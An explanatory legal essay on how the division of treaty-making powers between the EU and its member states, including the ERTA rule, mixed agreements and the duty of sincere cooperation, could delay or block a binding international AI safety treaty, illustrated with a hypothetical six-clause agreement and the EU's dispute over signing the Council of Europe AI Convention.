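# How conflicts between legal orders could block a binding international AI safety agreement

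## What a binding AI safety agreement is, and how the EU joins treaties

A binding AI safety agreement is a treaty that obliges its parties under international law to limit, test or monitor advanced AI. As of December 2026, no known treaty does this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, although researchers have published drafts of one and the United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks. Explanations for the lack of a treaty usually start with rivalry and mistrust between governments, but law is a less familiar part of the explanation. Each state that might join is a legal order, a system of law with its own sources, courts and rule for deciding which law prevails. The European Union (EU) is also a legal order, layered over those of its 27 member states. A government may therefore negotiate and sign a treaty that its own parliament or courts then block.

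### From signature to binding force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out how states make treaties. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Once negotiators have settled a text, states sign it. For most large treaties, signing only signals that a state intends to join. A signatory must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to carry the treaty out. A state later formally accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, usually with its parliament's approval. The obligations begin when the treaty enters into force under the conditions set in its text, typically a minimum number of ratifications.

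Years can pass between these steps. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention) for signature in September 2024. The full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* entry lists 20 states and the EU as signatories, and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a 2025 policy brief by Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. The United States signed on the opening day, under President Biden,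 but Hoxtell thinks it is highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump.

Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty that binds it. Article 46 allows only a narrow exception, for consent that manifestly broke a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. Nigeria invoked this exception before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, to contest a boundary declaration that its head of state had signed, but lost in 2002.

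Countries differ in how their courts treat treaties. In some, such as the Netherlands, judges can apply a sufficiently precise treaty provision directly and set aside a conflicting statute. In others, such as the United Kingdom, a treaty generally has no effect in court until parliament passes a law to implement it. Suppose a treaty obliged Britain to stop a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, and Parliament had passed no such law. If the company running it challenged the government's order to stop, a British judge would probably have to rule for the company. Britain would then be in breach of the treaty even though the judge had applied British law correctly.

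When the EU ratified the AI Convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's duties to private companies through the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), its main law on artificial intelligence.

### The EU and the Council of Europe

People often confuse the two organisations, partly because they share a flag and 27 members.

| | European Union | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 27 states | 46 states: all 27 EU members and others such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine |
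| Main work | Legislation on trade, competition, technology and much else, which takes effect inside the member states | Treaties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, most of which states may join or not |
| Court | Court of Justice, in Luxembourg | European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) |
| Law the court interprets | EU law | The European Convention on Human Rights |
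| Main text on AI | AI Act | AI Convention |

Neither court can overturn the other's judgments. All 27 EU members are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, so their governments answer to both courts, but the EU itself is still not a party. The Council of the EU, usually just "the Council", is the EU institution in which ministers from the national governments vote. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the Council of Europe.

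### How the EU makes a treaty

A state can in principle sign a treaty on any subject, but the EU has only the powers that its members gave it in two founding treaties, the Treaty on European Union and the longer Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). Lawyers call this principle conferral and each power a competence. Where EU competence covers only part of a treaty's subject, the EU and its member states usually all become parties, which makes the treaty a mixed agreement.

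Article 218 TFEU sets out how the EU joins treaties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommends opening negotiations, unless the agreement is mainly about foreign and security policy, in which case the EU's foreign policy chief does so. The Council authorises the talks and may give instructions to the negotiator, normally the Commission. When the text is ready, the Council authorises signature. It later decides whether to conclude the agreement, which is the EU's equivalent of a state's decision to ratify. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. A treaty needs unanimity if it covers a subject on which EU legislation would need it, and one government can then block it.

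For many agreements, the Council must first obtain the European Parliament's consent. An AI safety treaty would almost certainly need it, because consent is compulsory for agreements that set up their own institutions and for those on subjects where Parliament legislates jointly with the Council, as it did with the AI Act. In July 2012 Parliament used this power to reject the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which the EU and 22 of its member states had already signed.

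Under Article 216 TFEU, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states. The Court of Justice treats these agreements as part of EU law, ranking above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act and below the founding treaties. If an agreement conflicted with the founding treaties, the EU could therefore owe its partners obligations that its own court would refuse to enforce.

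Before the EU concludes an agreement, Article 218(11) allows any member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission to ask the Court of Justice whether the planned text is compatible with the founding treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement cannot enter into force for the EU unless the negotiators amend it or the member states revise the founding treaties, which all 27 must ratify. In December 2014 an adverse opinion stopped the EU from joining the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU's treaty partners may therefore have to renegotiate a finished text because of an opinion from a court on which they have no judge.

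Under Article 344 TFEU, the member states undertake not to submit a dispute about the interpretation or application of the founding treaties to "any method of settlement other than those provided for therein". The Court of Justice reads this to cover EU legislation and agreements that the EU has joined as well. If Ireland accused France of letting a data centre evade an AI treaty whose rules overlapped with the AI Act, Ireland would have to sue in the Court of Justice. Going to the treaty's own tribunal instead could breach EU law, even if the treaty clearly allowed it.

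### AI agreements in late 2026

Governments have issued many declarations about AI but accepted few legal obligations. According to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*, the EU and 27 countries committed to global cooperation on the risks of advanced AI at the AI safety summit in Britain in November 2023, and in Seoul in May 2024 the EU and ten countries agreed to launch a network of AI safety institutes. These were political promises, so a state that ignored them would not have broken any law.

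In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military AI. Governments exchange views in the Dialogue, but it cannot adopt binding rules. Secretary-General António Guterres, who has repeatedly called for guardrails, is stepping down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical.

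The United States and China have moved faster, though without a treaty. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*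 (2026) that Xi urged coordination against AI security risks so that AI "always remains under human control".

An understanding that a minister describes on television has little legal weight. The Vienna Convention deals with written agreements, and such an understanding leaves no text for a parliament to ratify or a court to apply. Trump also used the Shenzhen gathering to oppose global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi may return to the subject in mid-December, when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

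China has meanwhile founded the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, as AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reported. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, and it is going through a treaty's usual stages. In November China became the first of 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China says the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and capacity building in the Global South, neither of which requires limits on AI models.

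That leaves the AI Convention, which the Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page describes as the first internationally binding legal text on AI. It sets out general principles on matters such as transparency, accountability and access to remedies. GPPi notes that it exempts national security, lets each party decide how far to apply its duties to private companies, and does not yet have a defined mechanism for checking compliance. A state could comply fully with the convention and still allow a company to train a model of any size.

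Texts that would restrict training have so far come from outside government. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China through an Executive Council, with those two as its initial members. They concede that the political will for this does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

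### The example agreement

The example agreement below, which no government has proposed, gives a definite text against which to judge legal obstacles. It puts into one treaty what Scher and colleagues would expect several to cover. Nuclear weapons were covered by several treaties, of which one set up the inspectorate, another barred the spread of the weapons and others limited American and Soviet arsenals. The example's assumed parties include the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and the EU's member states. It leaves open whether the EU itself signs, because that is one of the legal questions.

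1. Registration. Developers must register every training run above a threshold of computing power, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a run uses. Safety advocates like this measure because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would be far stricter, with monitoring from 10^22 and a ban above 10^24. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. At that rate a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 10^22 in four years, so somebody must have the power to lower the threshold without a fresh round of ratifications.

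2. Safety tests before release. A party must test each registered model, or have an approved body do so, and must block its release if it fails. The purpose is to discover dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, before the public has access to them. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects with China is the nearest official step. Scher and colleagues think that tests at this stage come too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and they want to stop such models from being trained at all.

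3. Chip exports. Parties may not export advanced AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to states outside the agreement, and they license exports among themselves. Without this clause an outsider could buy the means to do what the members had renounced. Scher and colleagues accordingly make export controls the starting point of their non-proliferation measures. Today the United States applies such controls on its own, with China as a main target: it tightened them again in November 2026.

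4. Inspection. International inspectors may enter data centres and laboratories, at short notice if another party raises a suspicion. Advocates insist on this because the main parties do not trust one another. Scher and colleagues expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same of China. Their draft would give inspectors continuing physical access and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of Nvidia hardware in 2025, outside a monitored site.

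5. Military and intelligence uses. The first four clauses apply to armed forces and intelligence services as well, and no party may let AI launch a major military operation without a human decision. The rule on human decisions follows Bessent's account of what Trump and Xi agreed. The wider rule answers a worry about secret projects: Scher and colleagues name covert state-backed work inside member countries as one of two main threats to their agreement, the other being countries that never join.

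6. A tribunal. An international tribunal settles disputes, its rulings bind the parties, and it can order a government to halt a training run. Advocates want an agreed way to settle accusations because the alternative is for each state to act on its own suspicions. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to disrupting another country's AI project, and the parties commit themselves to a dispute resolution process so that they rarely need such measures. The power to order a halt matters because a training run can be over in a few months, and a ruling that arrived after the model existed would have little left to prevent.

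## Who may sign: powers split between the EU and its member states

Before the EU or any of its members signs a treaty, lawyers in Brussels and the national capitals have to settle, subject by subject, who has the power to make the promises in it. The answer depends partly on the founding treaties and partly on the legislation the EU has already passed, so it can change even if the founding treaties stay the same.

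### The ERTA rule

In the 1960s European governments negotiated an agreement on the working hours of lorry and bus crews. Five of the six members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, signed a version in 1962, but too few states ratified it, and talks resumed in 1967. In March 1969 the Community passed its own regulation on driving and rest times. A year later the ministers in the Council agreed that the six governments would finish the negotiations and join the agreement themselves. The Commission sued, arguing that only the Community could now negotiate and join it.

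The Council relied on the principle of conferral, since the transport chapter of the founding treaty did not mention agreements with outside countries. The Court of Justice (1971) rejected this argument in its ERTA judgment, named after the European road transport agreement. It held that once the Community has adopted common rules, member states, "acting individually or even collectively", may not take on obligations to outside countries that affect those rules. Otherwise a government could use a treaty to undo what it had accepted in legislation. If Belgium promised Switzerland longer driving hours than the regulation allowed, Belgian courts would face two conflicting sets of law.

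The Commission still lost the case. Much of the work on the agreement predated the 1969 regulation, and the judges thought that announcing a new division of powers so late might have wrecked the talks, as the Commission's own representative had admitted. They therefore let the six governments conclude the agreement on the Community's behalf. A long AI negotiation could face the same difficulty if the EU legislates during the talks and so changes who may conclude the agreement.

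The Lisbon Treaty, in force since December 2009, wrote the ERTA rule into Article 3(2) TFEU, which gives the EU exclusive competence to conclude an agreement where concluding it "may affect common rules or alter their scope". Where the EU has exclusive competence, its member states may not sign a treaty on the subject unless the EU empowers them to. Article 3(1) lists subjects on which the EU's competence is exclusive whether or not it has legislated. Of these, the common commercial policy, the EU's name for trade policy, matters most for AI.

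The "may affect" test is easy to meet. A treaty can affect EU rules without contradicting them or covering exactly the same ground. It is enough that the treaty falls within an area that EU rules already cover "to a large extent". Governments had tried to limit this kind of expansion of EU power through a protocol to the founding treaties, which provides that when the EU legislates in an area, it takes over only the elements that its legislation governs. In *European Commission v Council of European Union* (2014), a dispute over who should negotiate an earlier Council of Europe convention, on broadcasters' rights, the Court of Justice held that the protocol does not apply to Article 3(2). It annulled the decision under which the EU and its members would have negotiated side by side.

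### What the AI Act changed

Until 2024 the EU had no general law on AI, and a member state could in principle have signed a treaty on how to test AI models. The EU then adopted the AI Act, mainly under Article 114 TFEU, which lets it harmonise national laws for the single market. Member states share this competence and may legislate until the EU does. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) describes the Act as fully harmonising the rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. Where the Act fully harmonises the rules, member states may neither relax them nor add to them.

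Under the ERTA rule, much of the power to make treaties about AI passed from the member states to the EU when it adopted the AI Act, a regulation that ministers could approve by qualified majority. The transfer required no amendment to the founding treaties and no approval from national parliaments. The Council has since relied on the ERTA reasoning to decide that the EU alone should join the AI Convention.

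The AI Act also leaves gaps in which member states keep their powers. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research and development on a model before its release. If a company trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research, most of the Act's duties probably do not apply. Some of the greatest worries about frontier AI concern these models, since laboratories keep stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. A treaty covering them would therefore fall in an area where there are few EU rules and the ERTA argument is weaker.

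### Three possible sets of signatories

The EU signs alone when its exclusive competence covers the whole treaty, apart from clauses of negligible scope. The Council and the European Parliament then approve it, and national parliaments do not ratify it.

The EU can also sign alone where it shares competence with its member states, if enough governments in the Council agree. Niedźwiedź sums this up as "shared is not always mixed" in her comment on a German lawsuit, *Case C-600/14 Germany v Council (OTIF)* (2019). Germany had objected when the Council set a common EU position on amendments to an international rail convention, on points where the EU had no legislation. The Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2017, holding that the EU may use a shared competence for the first time by acting internationally, even if it has not yet passed legislation on the subject.

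Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court in the German case, argued that EU law requires the EU and its members to sign a treaty together, as a mixed agreement, only when one part of it falls within the EU's powers, another falls exclusively within the members' powers, and neither part is merely incidental to the other. Mixed agreements are far more common than this rule requires, because governments often choose them to keep a direct role. Each member then ratifies the treaty under its own constitution, which in Belgium can involve the regional parliaments.

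Member states sign without the EU when a subject lies outside EU competence, or when the EU leaves a shared competence unused. They may also have to do so when a treaty admits only states. *EU External Relations* (2015) notes that the EU may then need to authorise its members to act in its interest, even on matters within its exclusive competence. The EU did this for the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which only states can join although parts of it concern trade.

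### Two clauses in the Singapore agreement

The EU and Singapore initialled a free trade agreement in September 2013. The Commission wanted the EU to conclude it alone and asked the Court of Justice whether that was possible. The European Parliament supported the Commission. Of the 28 member governments at the time, 24 filed written arguments, and all of them opposed the Commission, as did the Council.

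The Court answered in May 2017, in Opinion 2/15. According to its *Press Release No 52/17* (2017), the EU had exclusive competence over nearly all of the agreement, including trade in goods and services, public procurement, intellectual property, competition, direct investment, and labour and environmental commitments. The two exceptions were portfolio investment, meaning the purchase of shares without any intention of running the company, and the procedure that let a foreign investor take a government to arbitration. Because of these exceptions, the EU could not conclude the agreement without its member states.

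The Commission argued that the EU had exclusive competence over portfolio investment because the founding treaties guarantee free movement of capital. The judges rejected this argument in *Opinion Free Trade Agreement EU and Singapore* (2017), holding that the ERTA rule protects legislation the EU has passed and does not extend to the founding treaties themselves. A general aim in those treaties, such as a safe single market, therefore would not give the EU exclusive competence over frontier AI, although detailed rules in the AI Act can.

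Investor arbitration failed for another reason. Whoever has power over an agreement's main obligations usually also has power over its clauses on committees, information exchange and dispute settlement. But investors could choose arbitration over the national courts, and the government concerned could not object. A system that takes cases away from national courts like this needs the member states' consent.

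The two exceptions also affected other chapters. The chapters on transparency, mediation and disputes between the parties applied to the whole agreement, including portfolio investment, so the EU could not approve them alone either. The same was true of the opening chapter, which set out the agreement's objectives.

Many readers took the opinion to mean that any clause under shared competence requires national ratification. Seven months later, in the German rail case, the Court explained that it had only acknowledged that the Council lacked the majority needed for the EU to act alone on portfolio investment, which is a shared competence. The obstacle for such clauses is political, and the Council could remove it with the required majority. The Court's requirement that member states consent to investor arbitration seems more like a fixed rule. The EU avoided the question by splitting the agreement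 in two. The trade part entered into force in November 2019 on the EU's approval alone, while the investment part still needed ratification by every member state.

### Who would sign the example agreement

Applying the same test to the six clauses of the example agreement gives only estimates, because the Court has never ruled on a similar text.

| Clause | Likely holder of the power | Legal basis | Certainty |
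|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration of training runs | EU alone for models headed for the market; probably shared for models that stay in the laboratory | Article 3(2) TFEU, through the AI Act | Fairly high for the former, low for the latter |
| 2. Safety tests before release | EU alone | Article 3(2) TFEU, through the AI Act | High |
| 3. Chip exports | EU alone | Articles 3(1) and 207 TFEU, on trade policy | High, unless the clause works as an embargo |
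| 4. Inspection | EU for commercial sites, member states for military ones | Follows the clause that the inspectors are checking | Moderate |
| 5. Military and intelligence uses | Member states | Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, on national security | High that the EU cannot sign this alone |
| 6. Tribunal | EU and member states together | Follows clauses 1 to 5 | High on who signs |

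Registration is the hardest obligation to classify as an EU or a member-state power. A developer must already notify the Commission within two weeks once a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, or once the developer learns that it will. The Commission can also change that threshold without a new law. A treaty with the same threshold would overlap with the Act almost completely. The threshold of 10^22 FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would cover many training runs that nobody has to report today. The Commission would argue that the relevant area is AI models in general, which EU rules cover to a large extent. A government that wanted to keep its power would answer that the area is training, which the Act mostly does not regulate until release. The outcome depends on how broadly judges define the area, which Article 3(2) does not specify.

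The AI Act already requires makers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A treaty that added an international pass mark for these evaluations would change how those provisions work, which is the situation the ERTA rule was made for.

Chip exports fall under trade policy. In its 1995 Werner judgment, the Court of Justice held that an export control remains trade policy even if its aims concern security. National authorities still issue the licences, however, and EU law allows them to impose some controls of their own on grounds of public security. The Netherlands has used this power to restrict exports of chip-making machines made by the Dutch company ASML. If clause 3 amounted to cutting off trade with particular countries, Article 215 TFEU would also require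 a prior foreign policy decision, which governments normally take unanimously. A single member state could then block the clause, even though member states have no power to sign it separately.

The Singapore opinion offers a helpful precedent for inspections. That agreement allowed each side to visit the other to verify its controls on food, animals and plants, and the Court treated the visits as accessory to the trade rules. Entering a private data centre at short notice would be more intrusive. The judges were also reassured that the agreement's general transparency rules did not affect how member states organise their courts and administration. A right of entry probably would, since national authorities would have to issue warrants and enforce them if an owner refused.

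The Court accepted in the Singapore opinion that the EU may submit to an international court's rulings, and it treated the power to agree on how disputes between the parties are settled as part of the power over the substance of the agreement. The example tribunal would also hear disputes about armed forces, so the EU could not accept all of its jurisdiction alone. If companies could sue there too, the objection to investor arbitration would probably apply as well. The Singapore opinion expressly left open the separate question of whether EU law allows such a tribunal at all.

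Clause 5 would make the whole example agreement mixed, because national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU and its member states would both sign, giving up to 28 signatures. Without clause 5, the EU could probably sign alone if the Council agreed to use the shared competences in the rest of the text, and one European approval would replace 27 national ones. If the United States and China insisted on a treaty among states, only the 27 member states would sign for Europe, acting partly on the EU's authority.

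China or the United States would also want to know whom to hold responsible for a breach. Under many mixed agreements, the EU files a declaration of which powers it holds. But its declaration for the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on toxic chemicals, states that the exercise of its competence is "by its nature, subject to continuous development". If a partner discovered an unregistered training run in Germany, the German government and the EU could each say the other was responsible.

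### What mixed agreements have cost

The best-known case is the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement between the EU and Canada (CETA). *The ratification of CETA in EU member states* (Hurrelmann, 2023) attributes its mixed status mostly to its provisions on investment. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, the French-speaking region of Belgium, voted against letting Belgium sign. The region, with about 3.6 million people, held up for two weeks an agreement the EU had negotiated for some 500 million. It gave way after Belgium obtained assurances, and EU and Canadian leaders signed on 30 October.

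Ten years later the ratifications are still incomplete. Carleton University's *Ratification tracker* counted 17 member states that had finished by August 2024, and HillNotes' *Ratifying the Canada–European Union Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement* (2025) counted the same number a year later. In September 2026 ten countries, including Belgium, had still not ratified, according to Euractiv's *Carney exhorte l'UE à ratifier l'accord commercial avec le Canada* (2026). In Ireland a Green member of parliament took the matter to the Supreme Court, which ruled in November 2022 that ratification would be unconstitutional unless the country first changed its Arbitration Act. The government introduced the change three years later, according to Carleton University.

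Hungary's new government tabled a bill on 30 November to ratify the EU's trade deal with Canada (The Canadian Press, *Hungary's new government tables legislation to ratify EU trade deal with Canada*, 2026). Brussels seems less eager to press the others to ratify. Canada's envoy to the EU said Brussels had removed a reference to ratification from the joint statement of a summit in Montreal (The Canadian Press, *Brussels removed talk of ratifying Canada trade deal in EU summit text*, 2026).

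Exporters have suffered less than this history suggests, because the EU and Canada have provisionally applied most of the agreement since 21 September 2017. Only some parts, notably investment protection and its court, still await ratification. Provisional application would help an AI safety treaty less, because the EU could apply the clauses on testing and chips but has no power to apply those on military sites. The United States and China would be unlikely to open their own laboratories to inspectors while waiting for the last parliament in Europe to ratify.

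A treaty with many parties can work differently, because the EU may be able to join while some of its members stay out. One example is the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, which the EU signed in June 2017. Several governments refused to ratify it, and the Council of the EU held back from concluding it for the EU while the members disagreed. The European Parliament asked the Court of Justice whether the Council had to wait for them. In Opinion 1/19, in October 2021, the Court answered that the Council may wait for a consensus among the members but is not legally obliged to. The EU joined in June 2023, for the parts of the convention within its exclusive competence, when six members had still not ratified. Political disagreement caused most of the six-year delay, and the convention's mixed form allowed that disagreement to hold up the EU's accession.

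Attempts to avoid national ratification can also lead to litigation. In January 2026 the European Parliament voted to ask the Court for an opinion on the EU's agreement with Mercosur, a South American trade bloc. One question was whether the Commission could lawfully separate the trade part so that national parliaments would have no vote on it. The Court took 22 months over the Singapore agreement and more than two years over the Istanbul Convention, and frontier AI developers release several generations of models in that time.

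### Sweden and the chemical PFOS

The EU and its member states are not always free to use the powers they hold. Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union requires them to cooperate sincerely with each other. Member states must help the EU carry out its tasks and refrain from anything that could jeopardise its objectives. The Court of Justice showed how strict this duty is in *Commission v Sweden* (2010).

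Sweden wanted a worldwide ban on PFOS, a toxic and long-lasting chemical, under the Stockholm Convention. The EU and all its members are parties to that convention. On 6 July 2005 a Council working party recognised that PFOS had the characteristics of a persistent pollutant, but postponed deciding which substances to propose under the convention. It wanted EU controls on PFOS first, and then a proposal to list the chemical under a regional agreement. The chair also warned that more listings under the Stockholm Convention could lead developing countries to ask for more aid. Eight days later Sweden submitted a proposal on its own.

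The EU had no rules on PFOS at the time, and the Commission did not claim that the EU's competence was exclusive. Sweden, supported by Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, argued that it was therefore free to act, especially as the Council had decided nothing. The Court ruled against Sweden, finding that the working party's minutes and earlier Council conclusions amounted to a common strategy of not proposing PFOS yet, even without a formal decision.

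The convention's voting rules were a major reason for this result. Either the EU casts one vote for each of its member states in the convention, or those states vote individually. If Sweden had voted for its own proposal, the EU could not have voted. The EU also lacked the votes to defeat a listing, so it might have been bound by a rule it had chosen not to seek. In 2009, a year before the judgment, the parties added PFOS to the convention's lists, as Sweden had wanted.

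A similar dispute could easily arise over clause 1. If tests showed that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could help someone design a pathogen, Denmark might want to propose a lower registration threshold at once, while a Council working party preferred to study the matter. If the Court found that the working party had a common strategy, Denmark would breach EU law by submitting its proposal, even if the EU and its members still shared power over such models. The duty also applies during negotiations. Once the Council has authorised the Commission to negotiate a treaty, members must at least cooperate closely with the Commission, which would restrict side talks on the same subject between, for example, France and the United States.

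### One voice or 27 seats

The Commission's first argument for the EU acting alone is that it strengthens the EU's bargaining power. When Sweden acted separately, the Commission complained that it had split the EU's representation, and the Court agreed that such conduct weakens the negotiating position of the EU and its members. The Commission also has a point about implementation, because if EU law will determine what an AI company in France or Poland must do, other countries may reasonably expect to deal with the body that makes that law. And a treaty that only the EU has to approve cannot be held up in a regional parliament.

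Governments reply with the principle of conferral. In the Swedish case, Denmark argued that sincere cooperation must not become a way to reallocate competence, and the United Kingdom said that the Commission's reading would give the EU exclusive competence in practice where it had none in law. Delgado Casteleiro and Larik share much of this concern in *The Duty to Remain Silent*. They conclude from three judgments that a duty of best efforts has become a strict duty not to act, and that it falls mainly on the member states.

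The Netherlands made a narrower objection, which is the most serious one for AI. Everyone agreed that PFOS was dangerous, yet Sweden was expected to wait for an EU decision without knowing when it would come. The Court denied that there had been a decision-making vacuum, and the Council did agree on other substances in April 2006, nine months after Sweden's proposal. Nine months is tolerable for a chemical that has been in use for decades, but it could be too long for a dangerous ability in a new AI model. In that case, a rule that stops the most alarmed government from speaking up would do harm.

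Disputes over this split of powers are routine. In *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, her advice to the Court on an Antarctic conservation dispute, Kokott (2018) began by saying that they arise "with great regularity". Erlbacher (2017) titled the last part of his survey, *Recent Case Law on the External Competences of the European Union*, "Years of litigation just to return to square one".

Governments have made sure that the AI Convention does not set a precedent for who signs later agreements. When the Council approved the Convention for the EU alone, it added in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that the division of competence for any future agreement, including one on AI, should depend on that agreement's specific features. The Council also said it was "of the utmost importance" that the member states keep their direct and active role. If negotiators ever produce a treaty on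 frontier models, the EU and its member states will have to argue again over who signs it.

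## The Council of Europe's AI convention: a dispute over who signs

The AI Convention is the first treaty on AI to go through the EU's procedure for joining treaties. The European Commission and the member governments argued for two years over who should join it. The governments usually sign Council of Europe conventions themselves, but the Commission wanted the EU to sign alone, under the ERTA rule. The Commission won in August 2024, on conditions that the governments wrote into the Council of the EU's decision. The convention has not entered into force, partly because EU law now keeps 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members from ratifying it.

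### The autumn of 2022

The Council of Europe had studied the idea of an AI treaty since 2019. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work in 2022, and on 30 June that year the Committee of Ministers, which represents the 46 member governments, told it to draft a binding text quickly. Every EU government had a seat and a vote on the Committee on Artificial Intelligence.

At the committee's second plenary meeting, in September, the Commission unexpectedly asked for more time to align the draft with the AI Act, then still a bill. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022), an article by a digital rights organisation, describes what followed. EU governments could no longer negotiate for themselves, and the Council had not yet authorised the Commission to negotiate for them. The committee postponed its November meeting until 2023. Talks resumed on 1 February,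 according to the European Commission's *Negotiations for an international convention on AI proceed*.

Commission officials deliberately caused some of this delay, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on seven interviews, one of them with a Commission representative. It found that they slowed the talks until they had a mandate, and that negotiations began in earnest only in spring 2023. They had a reason to wait, because if the convention had defined an AI system more broadly than the AI Act, the EU would have had to amend its new law or stay out of the treaty. The two texts now share a definition based on one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

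Global Partners Digital pointed out that the delay would make states outside the EU, which had no AI Act on the way, wait longer for any binding rules. Hoxtell also reports that the Commission's tactics caused friction with other delegations.

### A mandate with conditions

The Commission had asked for its mandate on 18 August 2022, and the governments took three months to grant it. They disagreed about what it should imply for their own powers. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022) contains two versions that the Czech government, which then chaired the Council's meetings, proposed in October. Both confined the Commission to matters within the EU's exclusive competence. Under option A, the convention could still cover national security, as its first draft did, and the mandate would mention a subject that fell partly within the EU's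 powers and partly within its members'. Under option B, the Commission would try to remove national security from the convention, to match the AI Act, and the mandate would not mention divided powers.

The treaty's scope therefore helped determine who would sign it. If the convention had imposed duties on national security agencies, the member states would have had a strong claim to join it themselves. The final text does not require parties to apply it to national security activities, which removed the most obvious reason for a mixed agreement.

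In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), the Commission objected to the limits. It said it was "legally incorrect" to restrict the mandate to exclusive competence, or to name a legal basis before anyone knew what the treaty would contain. It also noted that the Council could not stop the EU's treaty partners from raising other subjects. The Commission added that the entire convention might fall within exclusive competence anyway, because it overlapped so much with the proposed AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), adopted on 21 November, still kept Article 114 TFEU as the legal basis.

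At that point the Commission was relying mainly on a law that did not yet exist. The Court of Justice does take foreseeable developments in EU law into account, but a bill can change or fail. The problem ended when the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, four weeks before the Council voted on signing the convention. In the ERTA case, EU legislation had come too late in the talks to change who concluded the road transport agreement, whereas the AI Act came in time, partly because of the Commission's slow start.

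### Nine weeks in the summer of 2024

The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and planned a signing ceremony in Vilnius for 5 September. On 26 June the European Commission proposed that the EU sign alone. It reasoned that the convention and the AI Act cover the same actors and activities, and share exclusions for research, defence and national security. Joining the convention could therefore affect EU rules, which would make the EU's competence exclusive.

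On 8 July, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU's signature of world's first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* that the Commission and EU countries were clashing over who had the competence to sign the convention. Most governments did not expect the EU to be ready by early September.

They reached a compromise in August and voted on it in writing. Voting closed on 28 August, eight days before the ceremony, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). Twenty-four governments voted in favour, three abstained and none voted against. Portugal, France and the Commission each added a statement for the record showing that they still disagreed.

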